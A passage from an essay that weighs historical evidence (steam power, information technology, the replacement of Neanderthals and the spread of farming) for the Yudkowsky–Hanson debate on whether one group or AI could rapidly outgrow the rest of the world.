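| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to growth was negligible for sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and peaked about a hundred years after the invention (Crafts 2004, *Steam as a general purpose technology*). One reason was cost. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that took the older Newcomen engines about 30 pounds, but water wheels remained cheaper for many users. In 1830 steam and water each supplied 160,000 horsepower. High-pressure engines, which cut the coal to 5 pounds, became worthwhile for textile mills only after boilers improved in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used nearly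 half of all steam power, while farms and most services used almost none. According to IMF (2025), such delays also arose because firms had to reorganise. They had to move workers into factories to use steam, and later to rebuild their production lines to use electricity.

The whole table adds up to about 21% (in logarithms) over 150 years, or three-tenths of one doubling. If only one country had used steam during that time, and it had started with 1% of world output, steam alone would have raised its share to about 1.2%.

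The table leaves out spillovers, meaning gains that steam made possible in other industries without any return to those who supplied it. Before 1850 these were probably small. The famous textile machines were first built to run on other kinds of power, and Britain's industrial cities had already grown up around canals. After 1850 spillovers may have been considerable, since better engines let factories grow larger and steamships made trade cheaper. Including them would raise the estimate of steam's total contribution and place even more of it after 1850.

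Growth accounting also overstates steam's contribution in one respect, because it credits steam with all the capital in engines and railways. Without steam, investors would have put at least some of that money into something else. A social saving leaves out the capital and so gives lower figures. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann, whose work Crafts draws on, estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. The truth probably lies between the two methods' estimates, but by either method, steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830.

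### Computers in America and Europe

Later technologies added more to growth and did so sooner. Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1899 and 1929. Nearly half of that estimate comes from spillovers, as factories replaced central drive shafts with separate electric motors. The figures for steam have no equivalent entry for spillovers.

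For computers, software and communications equipment, Crafts reports estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American business outside farming.

| Period | Information technology, points a year | Growth of output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 2.43 |

Information technology is the only family of technologies here that contributed more than a point a year. Between the last two periods its contribution rose by 0.92 points and overall growth by 0.89, so on these figures it accounts for the entire acceleration. Part of the difference from steam comes from measurement. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements, and nobody has done that for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points.

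The boost lasted only from 1995 to 2004, according to Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*. They find a contribution of 0.64 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2012, slightly below the rate before 1995. By then much of the manufacturing had also left the country. The share of American business output that came from making computers, communications equipment and semiconductors had fallen by more than 70% from its 2000 peak.

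If leading in a technology makes a country grow faster, the United States should have pulled ahead of Europe after the mid-1990s, and it did. American productivity growth rose while Europe's fell (van Ark, O'Mahoney and Timmer, 2008, *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*). Timmer and van Ark (2005) found that investment in information technology, together with efficiency gains in producing it, explained almost all of America's lead in productivity growth over the European Union between 1995 and 2001.

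So a technological leader can gain on other rich countries, and the link between the technology and the gain is fairly well documented here, but the gain is small. A country with a quarter of world output that grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else for nine years ends with just under 27%. The comparison with Europe also somewhat overstates the effect of computers, because European firms were cutting other kinds of investment at the time, which would have slowed productivity growth anyway.

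### Wide adoption against early invention

European firms could buy the same computers as American firms, which suggests that inventing them was not the main advantage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds a general theory on this point in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). He argues against the common view that a country rises by dominating a few new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting monopoly profits until foreigners catch up. On that view, the profits come early and go to the country that innovates first, and a handful of industries produce most of the growth.

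Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. These are technologies such as electricity that keep improving, come to be used throughout the economy and depend on further inventions by their users. Their largest effects come late, after many industries have adopted them, and no country monopolises them. The country that adopts them most widely gains the advantage, and in his account adoption depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers a country trains. France, for example, had trouble adopting new machinery during the first industrial revolution because it lacked Britain's supply of skilled mechanics.

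Ding tests the theory on Britain's rise, America's overtaking of Britain before 1914, and Japan's challenge to America in the late twentieth century. In the British case he gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery than to profits from cotton. Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain, which he attributes to the spread of machine-made interchangeable parts across American industry. Japan is the most useful case because, as his doctoral thesis of the same title finds, it came to dominate the production of important information technologies while America led in using them. Japan's productivity had been catching up with America's but stopped doing so in the 1990s.

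Crafts's figures for steam fit Ding's timing well. A country that had monopolised steam engines until 1830 and then lost its lead would have missed nearly all of their contribution to growth. The American figures for computers fit less well. Of the 1.79 points in 1996–2001, 0.77 came from efficiency gains among the firms that made the equipment, so producing the technology also added substantially to growth. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of adoption from that of other differences between the winners and their rivals, such as America's size and natural resources. However, Ding made the test harder for his own theory by choosing cases that seemed to favour the rival one.

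His argument gives more reason to doubt that an inventor could keep a lasting lead than that a country could. If growth depends on thousands of engineers fitting a technology to hundreds of industries, a single laboratory or firm can't do the work alone, but a large country with good technical schools might stay ahead for decades. The argument would be much weaker for a technology that could do the engineers' work itself.

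### Many inventions at once

Britain's productivity growth rose after 1780, well before steam contributed much. Crafts puts the increase at a little under half a percentage point a year compared with 1700–1780. He estimates that six modernising sectors (cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways) together contributed 0.46 of the 0.78 percentage points by which output per worker grew each year between 1780 and 1860. That contribution is close to the size of the whole acceleration, but the comparison is rough because some of these industries were already improving before 1780. Steam added only 0.02 points a year before 1830, too little to explain the acceleration, which also took spinning machines, new ways of refining iron, better ships and many smaller improvements.

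However, growth accounting credits each gain to the industry where it appears, which matters for Yudkowsky's argument. If an innovation mainly made other inventions come faster, its benefits would be spread across cotton, iron and other industries, and hardly any would be counted under its own name. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as "the invention of a new method of invention". If that counts as a single innovation, it was far larger than steam, and the small figures for steam are weak evidence of how large such an innovation can be.

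British total factor productivity (TFP) still grew slowly, by 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 0.75% a year over the following four decades, according to Crafts's figures. At the faster rate, TFP takes more than ninety years to double.

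## The origin of humans: one species that outgrew its relatives

No invention in the economic records let its owners outgrow the rest of the world, but humans have outgrown all the other apes. About eight billion people are alive today, compared with fewer than a million chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orang-utans combined. Our closest relatives, the Neanderthals and Denisovans, were two kinds of human that lived in Europe and Asia, and they no longer exist as populations. This is the best historical case for a local acceleration, and Yudkowsky has used it since 2008.

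Hanson has not been quite consistent about this. In *AI Risk Again*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he groups the human revolution with farming and industry as events in which "large parts of the relevant prior world exploded together". That description is hard to defend for the human revolution unless "relevant" excludes every other species. In the 2008 debate, he had conceded that humans displaced their rivals and tried to explain why this would not happen again.

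### How the other humans disappeared

The oldest known fossils of our species come from Africa and are about 300,000 years old. Some groups reached the Near East more than 100,000 years ago, but they contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of people alive today. The ancestors of most people outside Africa left Africa much later, probably between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago. Genetic estimates of the size of that founding group range from about one thousand to a few thousand breeding adults. These are effective sizes, which describe an idealised population with the same genetic variety, so the real number of people was probably several times larger.

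Neanderthals were in decline by about 40,000 years ago, according to *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?*, although some disputed radiocarbon dates suggest they survived in Asia until 24,000 years ago. *Neandertal Demise* finds that they shared western Europe with modern humans for thousands of years, even if one ignores the more controversial dates. Nobody has a firm date for the last Denisovans, whom researchers know mainly from DNA and a few bones.

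Archaeologists are unlikely to find the first or last member of a group, so the known finds tend to make overlaps look too short. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens and Neandertals* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) corrects for this by using the known dates to estimate how much earlier and later each group was present. It estimates that the two groups overlapped for 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain. For Europe as a whole, the overlap may have been 5,000 or 6,000 years.

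The replacement also happened at different times in different places, and modern humans did not always push anyone out. In Cantabrian Spain, radiocarbon dates in *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* imply that the Mousterian, the main Neanderthal toolmaking tradition, ended at least 1,800 years before the typical tools of modern humans appeared. A later tradition that archaeologists often attribute to Neanderthals did overlap with those tools. Whether the two groups ever lived near each other in Portugal depends on disputed dates from one cave. *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia* reports that a layer without artefacts separates the last Neanderthals from the first modern humans at sites across western Eurasia. Cold, dry periods may have emptied the land before modern humans arrived. Other proposed causes of the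 Neanderthals' disappearance include modern humans' better hunting, violence and disease.

Ancient genomes show that the two groups also interbred several times, including in Europe, according to *Direct radiocarbon dating and genetic analyses on the purported Neanderthal mandible*. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa usually carry about 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA. Denisovan DNA makes up a few per cent of the genomes of Aboriginal Australians and people in New Guinea, and much less elsewhere.

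### The four measurements

The case really contains two comparisons, and they give very different numbers.

| | People and other great apes | Modern humans and other humans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | about 1%, if the other apes numbered a million | unknown; a few thousand breeding adults left Africa |
| Excess growth | 0.0003% a year | 0.3–0.7% a year in France and northern Spain |
| Length of lead | two million years so far | 1,400–2,900 years in that region, perhaps 20,000 overall |
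| Largest share | over 99.9% | everyone alive, and most of their ancestry |

The first column uses Hanson's estimates of ten thousand people two million years ago and about four million just before farming. That is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years on average. Nobody knows how many other great apes there were, but if their number stayed at a million, people would have gone from about 1% of the total to 80%, passing half after roughly 1.5 million years. By the test set out at the start, this counts against Hanson.

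The takeover was also extremely slow. An advantage of 0.0003% a year would have been impossible to notice even over a thousand lifetimes.

Growth that slow can't explain why the Neanderthals disappeared. A population that doubles every 230,000 years grows by only 6% in 20,000 years, yet modern humans replaced every other kind of human within about that time. They must have grown mainly by occupying land that other humans had held or had recently abandoned.

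Modern humans needed only a small advantage to replace the Neanderthals. To go from 1% to 99% of the population of France and northern Spain during the estimated overlap, they had to grow 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the Neanderthals, whose numbers were presumably falling. With generations of 28 years, that is an advantage of 9% to 20% per generation. A few more surviving children in each band would have been enough, so the Neanderthals' complete disappearance is weak evidence that they were much less able.

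The leading group's starting share depends on whom one counts. The people who left Africa were a tiny part of humanity, but those who stayed belonged to the same species and presumably had much the same brains. Neanderthal genomes have little variety, which suggests a small population, so our species as a whole may already have made up a large share of all humans before the spread began.

### Yudkowsky's argument from brains

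For Yudkowsky, the comparison with chimpanzees matters more than the one with Neanderthals. After human ancestors appeared, natural selection kept making small genetic changes at about its usual pace, and after a few million years one line of apes was on its way to building cities and spacecraft. So a process that is not itself improving can produce a modest change in brains, which can lead to an enormous gain in capability.

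In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggests that each mental improvement made the next one more valuable. Apes that could model the minds of others may have become better at modelling their own, which may have helped with language. Language then made politics possible, which rewarded the ability to outwit rivals. He calls this "an unoriginal guess" and admits that the sample size is one. He compares the process to the first nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.9994 further splits, the chain reaction dies out, but at 1.0006, which the reactor reached in 1942, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

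In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of humans' intellectual advantage comes from how their brains process information. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough to produce a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. He also points out that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work, so the quality of minds must matter more than their number.

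He wrote an imaginary dialogue to show how economic reasoning, applied in advance, might have failed. A sceptic who has seen only natural selection insists that chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genes with humans, will be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas. Even if they are worse at everything, he says, comparative advantage means that humans will still trade with them. The other speaker replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can ever give in return is worth.

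Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and people with the 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research since 1955 is about one year. The post calls this comparison forced, and the two histories need not run in proportion. But it shows why a process that took millions of years can look sudden to Yudkowsky and slow to Hanson.

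### Brains or culture

Hanson replies that the gain came from culture. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he says that human ancestors passed a threshold in their ability to learn from one another. To learn a skill by imitation, an animal has to watch closely, relate the movements it sees to its own body, and control its hands well enough to repeat them. He thinks chimpanzees fall slightly short on each of these, and that their mouths are worse at making distinct sounds. He reads the research as showing that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, with some parts working somewhat better. Once knowledge could build up from one generation to the next, it grew far faster than genes could change.

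Many anthropologists would agree that culture is important. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that human cleverness comes from sharing information within communities over generations rather than from innate brainpower. For example, in 1854 an American expedition led by Isaac Strain got lost in the rainforest of Darién, in what is now Panama, and several men starved. They had large brains and language, but they couldn't make suitable fish-hooks or tell which plants were safe to eat. The local Cuna had lived well there for centuries.

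Brain size does not explain the timing well. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and modern humans existed for more than 200,000 years before their lasting spread out of Africa. Language may have made the difference, but speech leaves no fossils, and estimates of its age range from well under 100,000 years to more than a million. The ability to form words is not enough to produce language, since parrots can form words but have never developed a language of their own.

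Still, culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk or absorb most of the human knowledge around them. A letter in the science review Inference describes the cultural brain hypothesis, on which brains and culture drove each other's growth. As knowledge accumulated, better learners had more of an advantage, and they added to that knowledge in turn. The letter also discusses adolescence, when people can already have children but usually put it off, which leaves more time for learning. These unusual traits don't prove which came first, since they may be results of human success.

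Hanson's account supports Yudkowsky more than it first appears to. If a few modest improvements carried apes over a threshold and everything else followed, then small changes in a mind can have huge effects, as Yudkowsky argued. Hanson has to reply that we have already crossed this particular threshold. People already share knowledge, so an AI that learned to do so would join an existing system rather than invent one.

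Hanson's main argument is about copying. The brain changes that made humans successful couldn't cross the species boundary, so they spread only as humans spread. People can also imitate each other's innovations, which limits the gains of whoever has them first. Yudkowsky replies that an AI's advantage would consist mostly of redesigned thinking methods, and that humans couldn't install "an improved cortical algorithm" in their own heads. Hanson then asks why other AIs couldn't copy it. That seems the better question, since no species boundary separates AI programs, though their owners can keep the details secret.

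The Neanderthals do not fit Hanson's explanation well. They could interbreed with modern humans, and the two groups overlapped in France and northern Spain for roughly 50 to 100 generations, which is plenty of time to copy a tool. Some archaeologists think late Neanderthals did copy some, but the Neanderthals still disappeared. If they were already few and dying out from cold, copying may have come too late to matter. Even so, being able to acquire innovations from modern humans was evidently not enough to save them.

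### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, accepts that the human case looks like evidence against his view. He replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. A process can improve smoothly at whatever it selects for while other abilities change abruptly, so a few simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at technology even though selection did not favor those changes. AI developers aim directly at usefulness and would presumably make such easy improvements early. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap from almost nothing to millions once it does.

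Christiano also argues that the human case can shift one's beliefs only so far. Suppose the rival views are that intelligence generally improves in jumps and that it generally improves smoothly. Even if it improves smoothly, the jump to humans would still appear if his story about selection were true, so

P(jump | smooth) ≥ P(his story | smooth).

Seeing humans appear multiplies the odds that intelligence is jumpy by P(jump | jumpy) / P(jump | smooth). The top of that fraction can't exceed 1, so the multiplier is at most 1 / P(his story | smooth). If one gave his story a 50% chance beforehand, the odds should at most double, and if one gave it 10%, they could rise tenfold.

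Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in 2021. Yudkowsky answered that explanations that dismiss the few inconvenient cases often don't deserve a high probability in advance. He also called the reply an argument from ignorance, because it goes from the fact that circumstances differ to assuming smooth progress by default, without showing that this default is right. In his view, humans are evidence about how minds work in general. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting neighbours produced brains that could later design nuclear power plants, though no ancestor had needed to. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, there must be some fairly small change that makes a mind capable in many fields at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

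Yudkowsky and Christiano could both be partly right. Yudkowsky's inference shows that such a change exists, but Christiano's point is about when people would find it and how much they could do with weaker systems before then. Engineers who pursue every gain in usefulness might reach general ability much more gradually than evolution did.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tested Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* by asking why other animals have so little culture. Perhaps culture becomes useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of transmission lasts 1 / (1 − *p*) steps on average, counting the one that fails. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that from 10 to 20, so slightly better learners can keep a skill alive for twice as long. If so, even direct selection for culture might have produced a jump. A commenter objected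 that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the total number of skills a group can keep might still rise smoothly.

Another possible explanation fits Christiano's view better. Selection on individuals could miss language, even though it would greatly benefit the group, because it is no use to the first animal that has it and speakers may lie. Ngo gave the two explanations probabilities of 40% and 45%, and gave the other 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are just very complex. He thought it about as likely as not that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along.

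The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison altogether. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, because genes don't record it. Culture let humans pass on more of what they learned, and Pope argues that the burst of progress that followed came from removing an obstacle that AI training does not have. His explanation is compatible with Hanson's and gives a reason the gain might happen only once. It doesn't rule out other obstacles whose removal would have a similar effect.

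### Does a change in brains count as a technology?

A better brain is not a technology in the ordinary sense. One group can buy, copy or steal a technology from another, but a better brain could only be inherited. The knowledge that humans accumulated is a technology, but chimpanzees couldn't use it without human brains.

Human origins therefore fall outside Hanson's claim if it covers only groups that can copy one another. But they contradict the broader claim that a small part of the world has never pulled ahead of the rest, because human ancestors pulled ahead of the other apes, though this took more than a million years.

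## Agriculture: separate origins, slow spread and the replacement of foragers

Farming is a fairer test of Hanson's claim than the origin of humans, because groups can pass seeds, animals and planting methods to one another but cannot pass on a better brain. The world's population grew from about four million foragers just before farming began to about a billion people in 1800, nearly all of them living on farmed food. Growth averaged 0.05% a year, some 150 times the rate over the previous two million years. The world as a whole clearly accelerated, but it is much less clear whether its parts accelerated together, and some archaeologists doubt that farming was the cause.

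### Many separate beginnings

People domesticate a species when their care changes it genetically. Domesticated wheat, for example, keeps its ripe grains on the stalk instead of scattering them. *Let’s go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies feed themselves, counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated species independently.

| Region | Early crops | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
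| Fertile Crescent (Near East) | wheat, barley, lentils, peas | 12,000–11,000 |
| Tropical America | squash | 10,000 |
| Mexico | maize | 9,000 |
| New Guinea | bananas | 7,000 |
| Northern China | millet | 6,500 |
| Central China | rice | 6,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | sorghum | 5,000 |
| Eastern North America | squash | 5,000 |

The date for tropical American squash comes from *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication*, which also lists the Andes, where the potato was domesticated, as a main centre of domestication. The Chinese dates come from *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a 2025 journal issue. The dates for maize, New Guinea, Africa and eastern North America are rough conventional estimates.

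These dates are all for plants that had already begun to change. People sowed and gathered wild cereals long before that, so farming itself began earlier, and its start is harder to date. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that specialists increasingly think early domestication was slow and unintended. If so, early farmers would not have had a finished invention to keep secret.

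*Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* places the beginnings of lasting agriculture, along with settled villages, cities and states, between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. That window is about 3% of the time our species has existed. Such close timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. If *n* groups each start at a random moment in a long period, the probability that they all start within some window covering a fraction *w* of it is

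*n* × *w*^(*n* − 1) − (*n* − 1) × *w*^*n*.

A fair calculation should leave out the Americas, which people reached late, and the earliest humans, who may have been unable to farm for other reasons. With only the six centres outside the Americas and a period of 50,000 years, *w* is 0.2 and the probability is still about one in 600.

Something probably affected the whole world at about the same time, and researchers usually suggest it was the climate. *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution* argues that people in some regions began using plants intensively as soon as the ice age climate gave way to a better one. It attributes the later starts elsewhere to slow innovation rather than slow population growth, because populations would always have grown fast enough to keep food scarce. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*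 treats population growth as both a cause and a result of farming in that region.

Farming's separate origins are strong evidence that the farming era did not depend on one band's lucky discovery. If nobody in the Fertile Crescent had ever planted anything, people in China and Mexico would presumably still have become farmers. A few of the eleven centres may have borrowed from others, but an ocean separated the American centres from the rest.

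However, a shared cause could still lead to farming at very different times. Farming began in the Fertile Crescent about 6,000 years earlier than in eastern North America, and each centre was at first a small area surrounded by foragers. The many separate origins show that no single group was indispensable to the invention of farming, but they don't show how long each group could stay ahead of its neighbours.

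### A kilometre a year

Europe has the best record of how quickly neighbouring foragers became farmers or were replaced by them. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) compared the dates of 735 early farming sites with their distances from possible starting points in the Near East. Farming advanced by 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year, or about 30 kilometres a generation, and took more than 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe.

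Farmers would have produced roughly this speed if their children simply settled a little further out. Suppose that the population at the frontier grows at a rate *a*, that people move a mean squared distance *m* in each generation, and that a generation lasts *T* years. The frontier then advances at

*v* = √(*a* × *m* / *T*) / (1 + *a* × *T* / 2).

The denominator allows for the years that children spend with their parents before moving. With population growth of 3.2% a year, *m* of 1,500 square kilometres and generations of 32 years, the frontier moves 0.8 kilometres a year. The full ranges that Pinhasi and colleagues took from anthropological studies give speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year. They knew of no model that predicted the observed speed from foragers copying farming, though this is weak evidence that copying was unimportant.

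The average speed includes some long halts. An analysis of 902 dates in *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* shows that farming spread more slowly as it approached the Atlantic coast. The farming frontier stayed south of Denmark for over a thousand years from about 5200 BC, then moved quickly as far as central Sweden after 4000 BC, according to Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*.

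Bantu-speaking farmers expanded across Africa slightly faster than farming spread across Europe. They set out from the borderlands of Cameroon and Nigeria between 5,000 and 4,000 years ago and reached the east coast of South Africa, some 4,400 kilometres away, about 1,600 years ago, averaging roughly one and a half kilometres a year. Farmers speaking Austronesian languages spread much faster. They had boats, and many of the remoter islands were uninhabited. They left Taiwan about 4,000 years ago and reached Tonga, 8,500 kilometres away, some 1,200 years later, averaging seven kilometres a year.

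Herding also spread through southern Africa at a fairly constant speed, starting from a site in Namibia dated to 280 BC. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* concludes that herding spread mostly because people copied their neighbours. A steady advance can therefore come from either migration or imitation.

### More births, and then more deaths

The frontier formula requires the farming population to grow by about 3% a year, but Hanson's farming mode doubles only about every 900 years, which is less than 0.1% a year. Evidence from cemeteries partly explains the difference. A population with a high birth rate has many children, and in prehistoric conditions many of them died, so the proportion of young skeletons in its cemeteries is a rough guide to fertility.

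The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared about 200 cemeteries and found that fertility rose abruptly after the change to farming. Archaeologists call this rise the Neolithic demographic transition. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, he estimated that fertility in the Levant, on the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, rose from 4.5 to 10 births per woman. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) also found a long-term rise in European fertility, and its estimates of growth from skeletons matched the numbers of radiocarbon dates reasonably well.

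A rise in births that large must have been followed fairly soon by a rise in deaths. If 4.5 births were just enough to replace the population, 10 births with unchanged death rates would multiply it by 2.2 in each generation. With generations of 28 years, that is 2.9% a year, close to what the frontier formula requires, and a village of a hundred would grow to a hundred thousand in about 240 years. Cemetery data can't be used to date the rise in deaths, because they don't give the death rate.

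### The same growth rate for foragers and farmers

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated population growth from radiocarbon dates. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable remains, so the number of dates from a period is a rough measure of how many people were alive. The researchers added up the probability distributions of 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado and corrected for the loss of older material. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, while the inhabitants were foragers, the population grew by 0.041% a year, a rate that doubles a population every 1,700 years.

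Early European farming societies grew at about the same rate as foragers. The populations of Australia and North America as a whole also grew at about that rate, as did the world population in estimates that don't use radiocarbon. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not speed up long-run population growth, and suggest that climate or human biology regulated growth everywhere.

If they are right, the period was even less local than Hanson thinks, but farming, one of his three great innovations, did not cause the acceleration. Forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado would have grown more than a hundred times faster than his hunting mode without inventing farming. In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary on the paper, Bettinger (2016) accepts the comparison and calls it compelling.

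Equal growth rates do not imply equal potential, though. People had arrived in the American West not long before the period began, so they had room to multiply. Growth of 0.041% a year for 7,000 years is an increase of about 18 times, which might be possible in a thinly settled region without any new way of getting food. The curve for Wyoming and Colorado then levels off and declines, although North America as a whole shows no such decline. Two populations that grow at the same rate can also differ greatly in how many people they support per square kilometre.

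### Why the averages are so low

Prehistoric population growth may have been far less steady than 0.04% suggests. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that most recorded forager populations grew by 1% to 3% a year. At those rates, a hundred people would have become billions in under 2,000 years, so prehistoric foragers must have lost most of their gains in repeated crashes.

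Tax records show that the number of taxpayers among the Sámi, the reindeer hunters of northern Scandinavia, collapsed twice in one part of Finland. The first collapse came between 1577 and 1590, when Swedish and Russian war parties were raiding the area. The number then grew rapidly before collapsing again between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and a shortage of game.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon would show such swings. They simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, and ran the usual analysis. The result showed the average population level but not the swings. On this evidence, the figure of 0.04% measures how fast the land's capacity to feed people rose, and we can learn little from it about births and deaths.

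This removes much of the conflict with the cemetery evidence. Suppose farming allows a region to support ten times as many people. At 1% growth a year, the population reaches the new limit in 230 years, and then growth nearly stops. Averaged over 7,000 years, the tenfold rise adds only 0.03 percentage points a year, so a burst that was obvious to the people living through it would be faint in the long-run average. In Britain and Ireland, the number of dates rose by more than 1% a year for part of the time between 4000 and 3850 BC, just as cereal farming arrived. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, growth picked up about a century after the first rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

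Still, 0.03 points is not negligible next to 0.04, so a lasting tenfold rise should leave some trace in a comparison of long-run rates. It may be hard to see partly because many early farming populations grew and then shrank. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a boom in most European regions after farmers arrived, a decline within a few hundred years, and later booms and busts around a rising trend. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* analyses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean and finds that the population began rising 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then fell for about a thousand years.

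The pattern of population decline after the adoption of farming is less certain outside Europe. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, say that nobody yet knows whether such declines are a normal consequence of early farming.

The climate explanation also has some support. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports that between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, populations on all six inhabited continents went through growth cycles of several centuries with matching rhythms, often in step with changes in solar activity. Some of that agreement might be artificial, because archaeologists everywhere convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates with very similar calibration curves, and Zahid and colleagues found that the curve can produce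 false spikes. Even if the shared rhythm is real, farmers could still have lived at a much higher density than foragers throughout.

### What genes say about growth

A growing population accumulates many rare genetic variants, so geneticists can estimate past growth from the DNA of living people. These estimates mostly show no sign of the farming revolution. In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) examined mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, from over 1,700 people in twenty populations. They found no change in population size that matched the arrival of farming in any region. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2011) report in *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* that mitochondrial DNA also suggests the main growth in East Asia began before farming. *Autosomal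 Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion* finds growth in Africa after 50,000 years ago but before farming, among the ancestors of both today's farmers and today's foragers.

Taken at face value, this is good evidence that forager populations were already growing. But it does little to show that farming changed nothing, because archaeologists have found a large increase in settlement that the same methods miss. Migration and mixing can also look like population growth or hide it, and the dates depend on an assumed mutation rate. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, partly avoided these problems by using ancient DNA to identify which maternal lines came from farmers and which from foragers. The farmers' lines, analysed separately, show an expansion.

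### Who became the farmers

Testing for a local acceleration means following the first group and its descendants, so it matters a great deal whether farming spread by migration or imitation. In 2005, estimates of Near Eastern farmers' share of European ancestry ranged from about 20% to 65%, depending on the genetic markers and the model. Those estimates used DNA from living people, whose ancestors also include later migrants.

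DNA from ancient skeletons has since shown that farming spread through most of Europe because farmers of Anatolian origin moved in, and that few local foragers converted to farming (Aoki 2020, *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic*). The foragers continued to live alongside them for some time. Aoki's model of three groups (incoming farmers, converts and foragers) produces this outcome only if conversion was rare and foragers competed more with the converts than with the incoming farmers.

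Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues estimated how long it took farmers to replace foragers in three regions of similar size. In their model, both groups can grow, contact between them can reduce the numbers of either, and some foragers become farmers. They kept the settings that best reproduced the radiocarbon record.

| Region | Start of farming | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared | Farmers' excess growth, points a year |
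|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | about 5600 BC | 175 | 341 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | about 4000 BC | 458 | 735 | 0.4 |
| Kyushu | about 1000 BC | 417 | 523 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues' estimate that there was initially about one farmer for every seven foragers. It includes immigration, conversion and the decline of the foragers, so the farmers' birth rate explains only part of it. In Denmark, foragers survived to the end of the period in more than half of the accepted simulations. The model can't show how often farmers prevailed over foragers, because the researchers allowed only outcomes in which the farmers survived. The samples were also small, with 58 to 102 dates per region.

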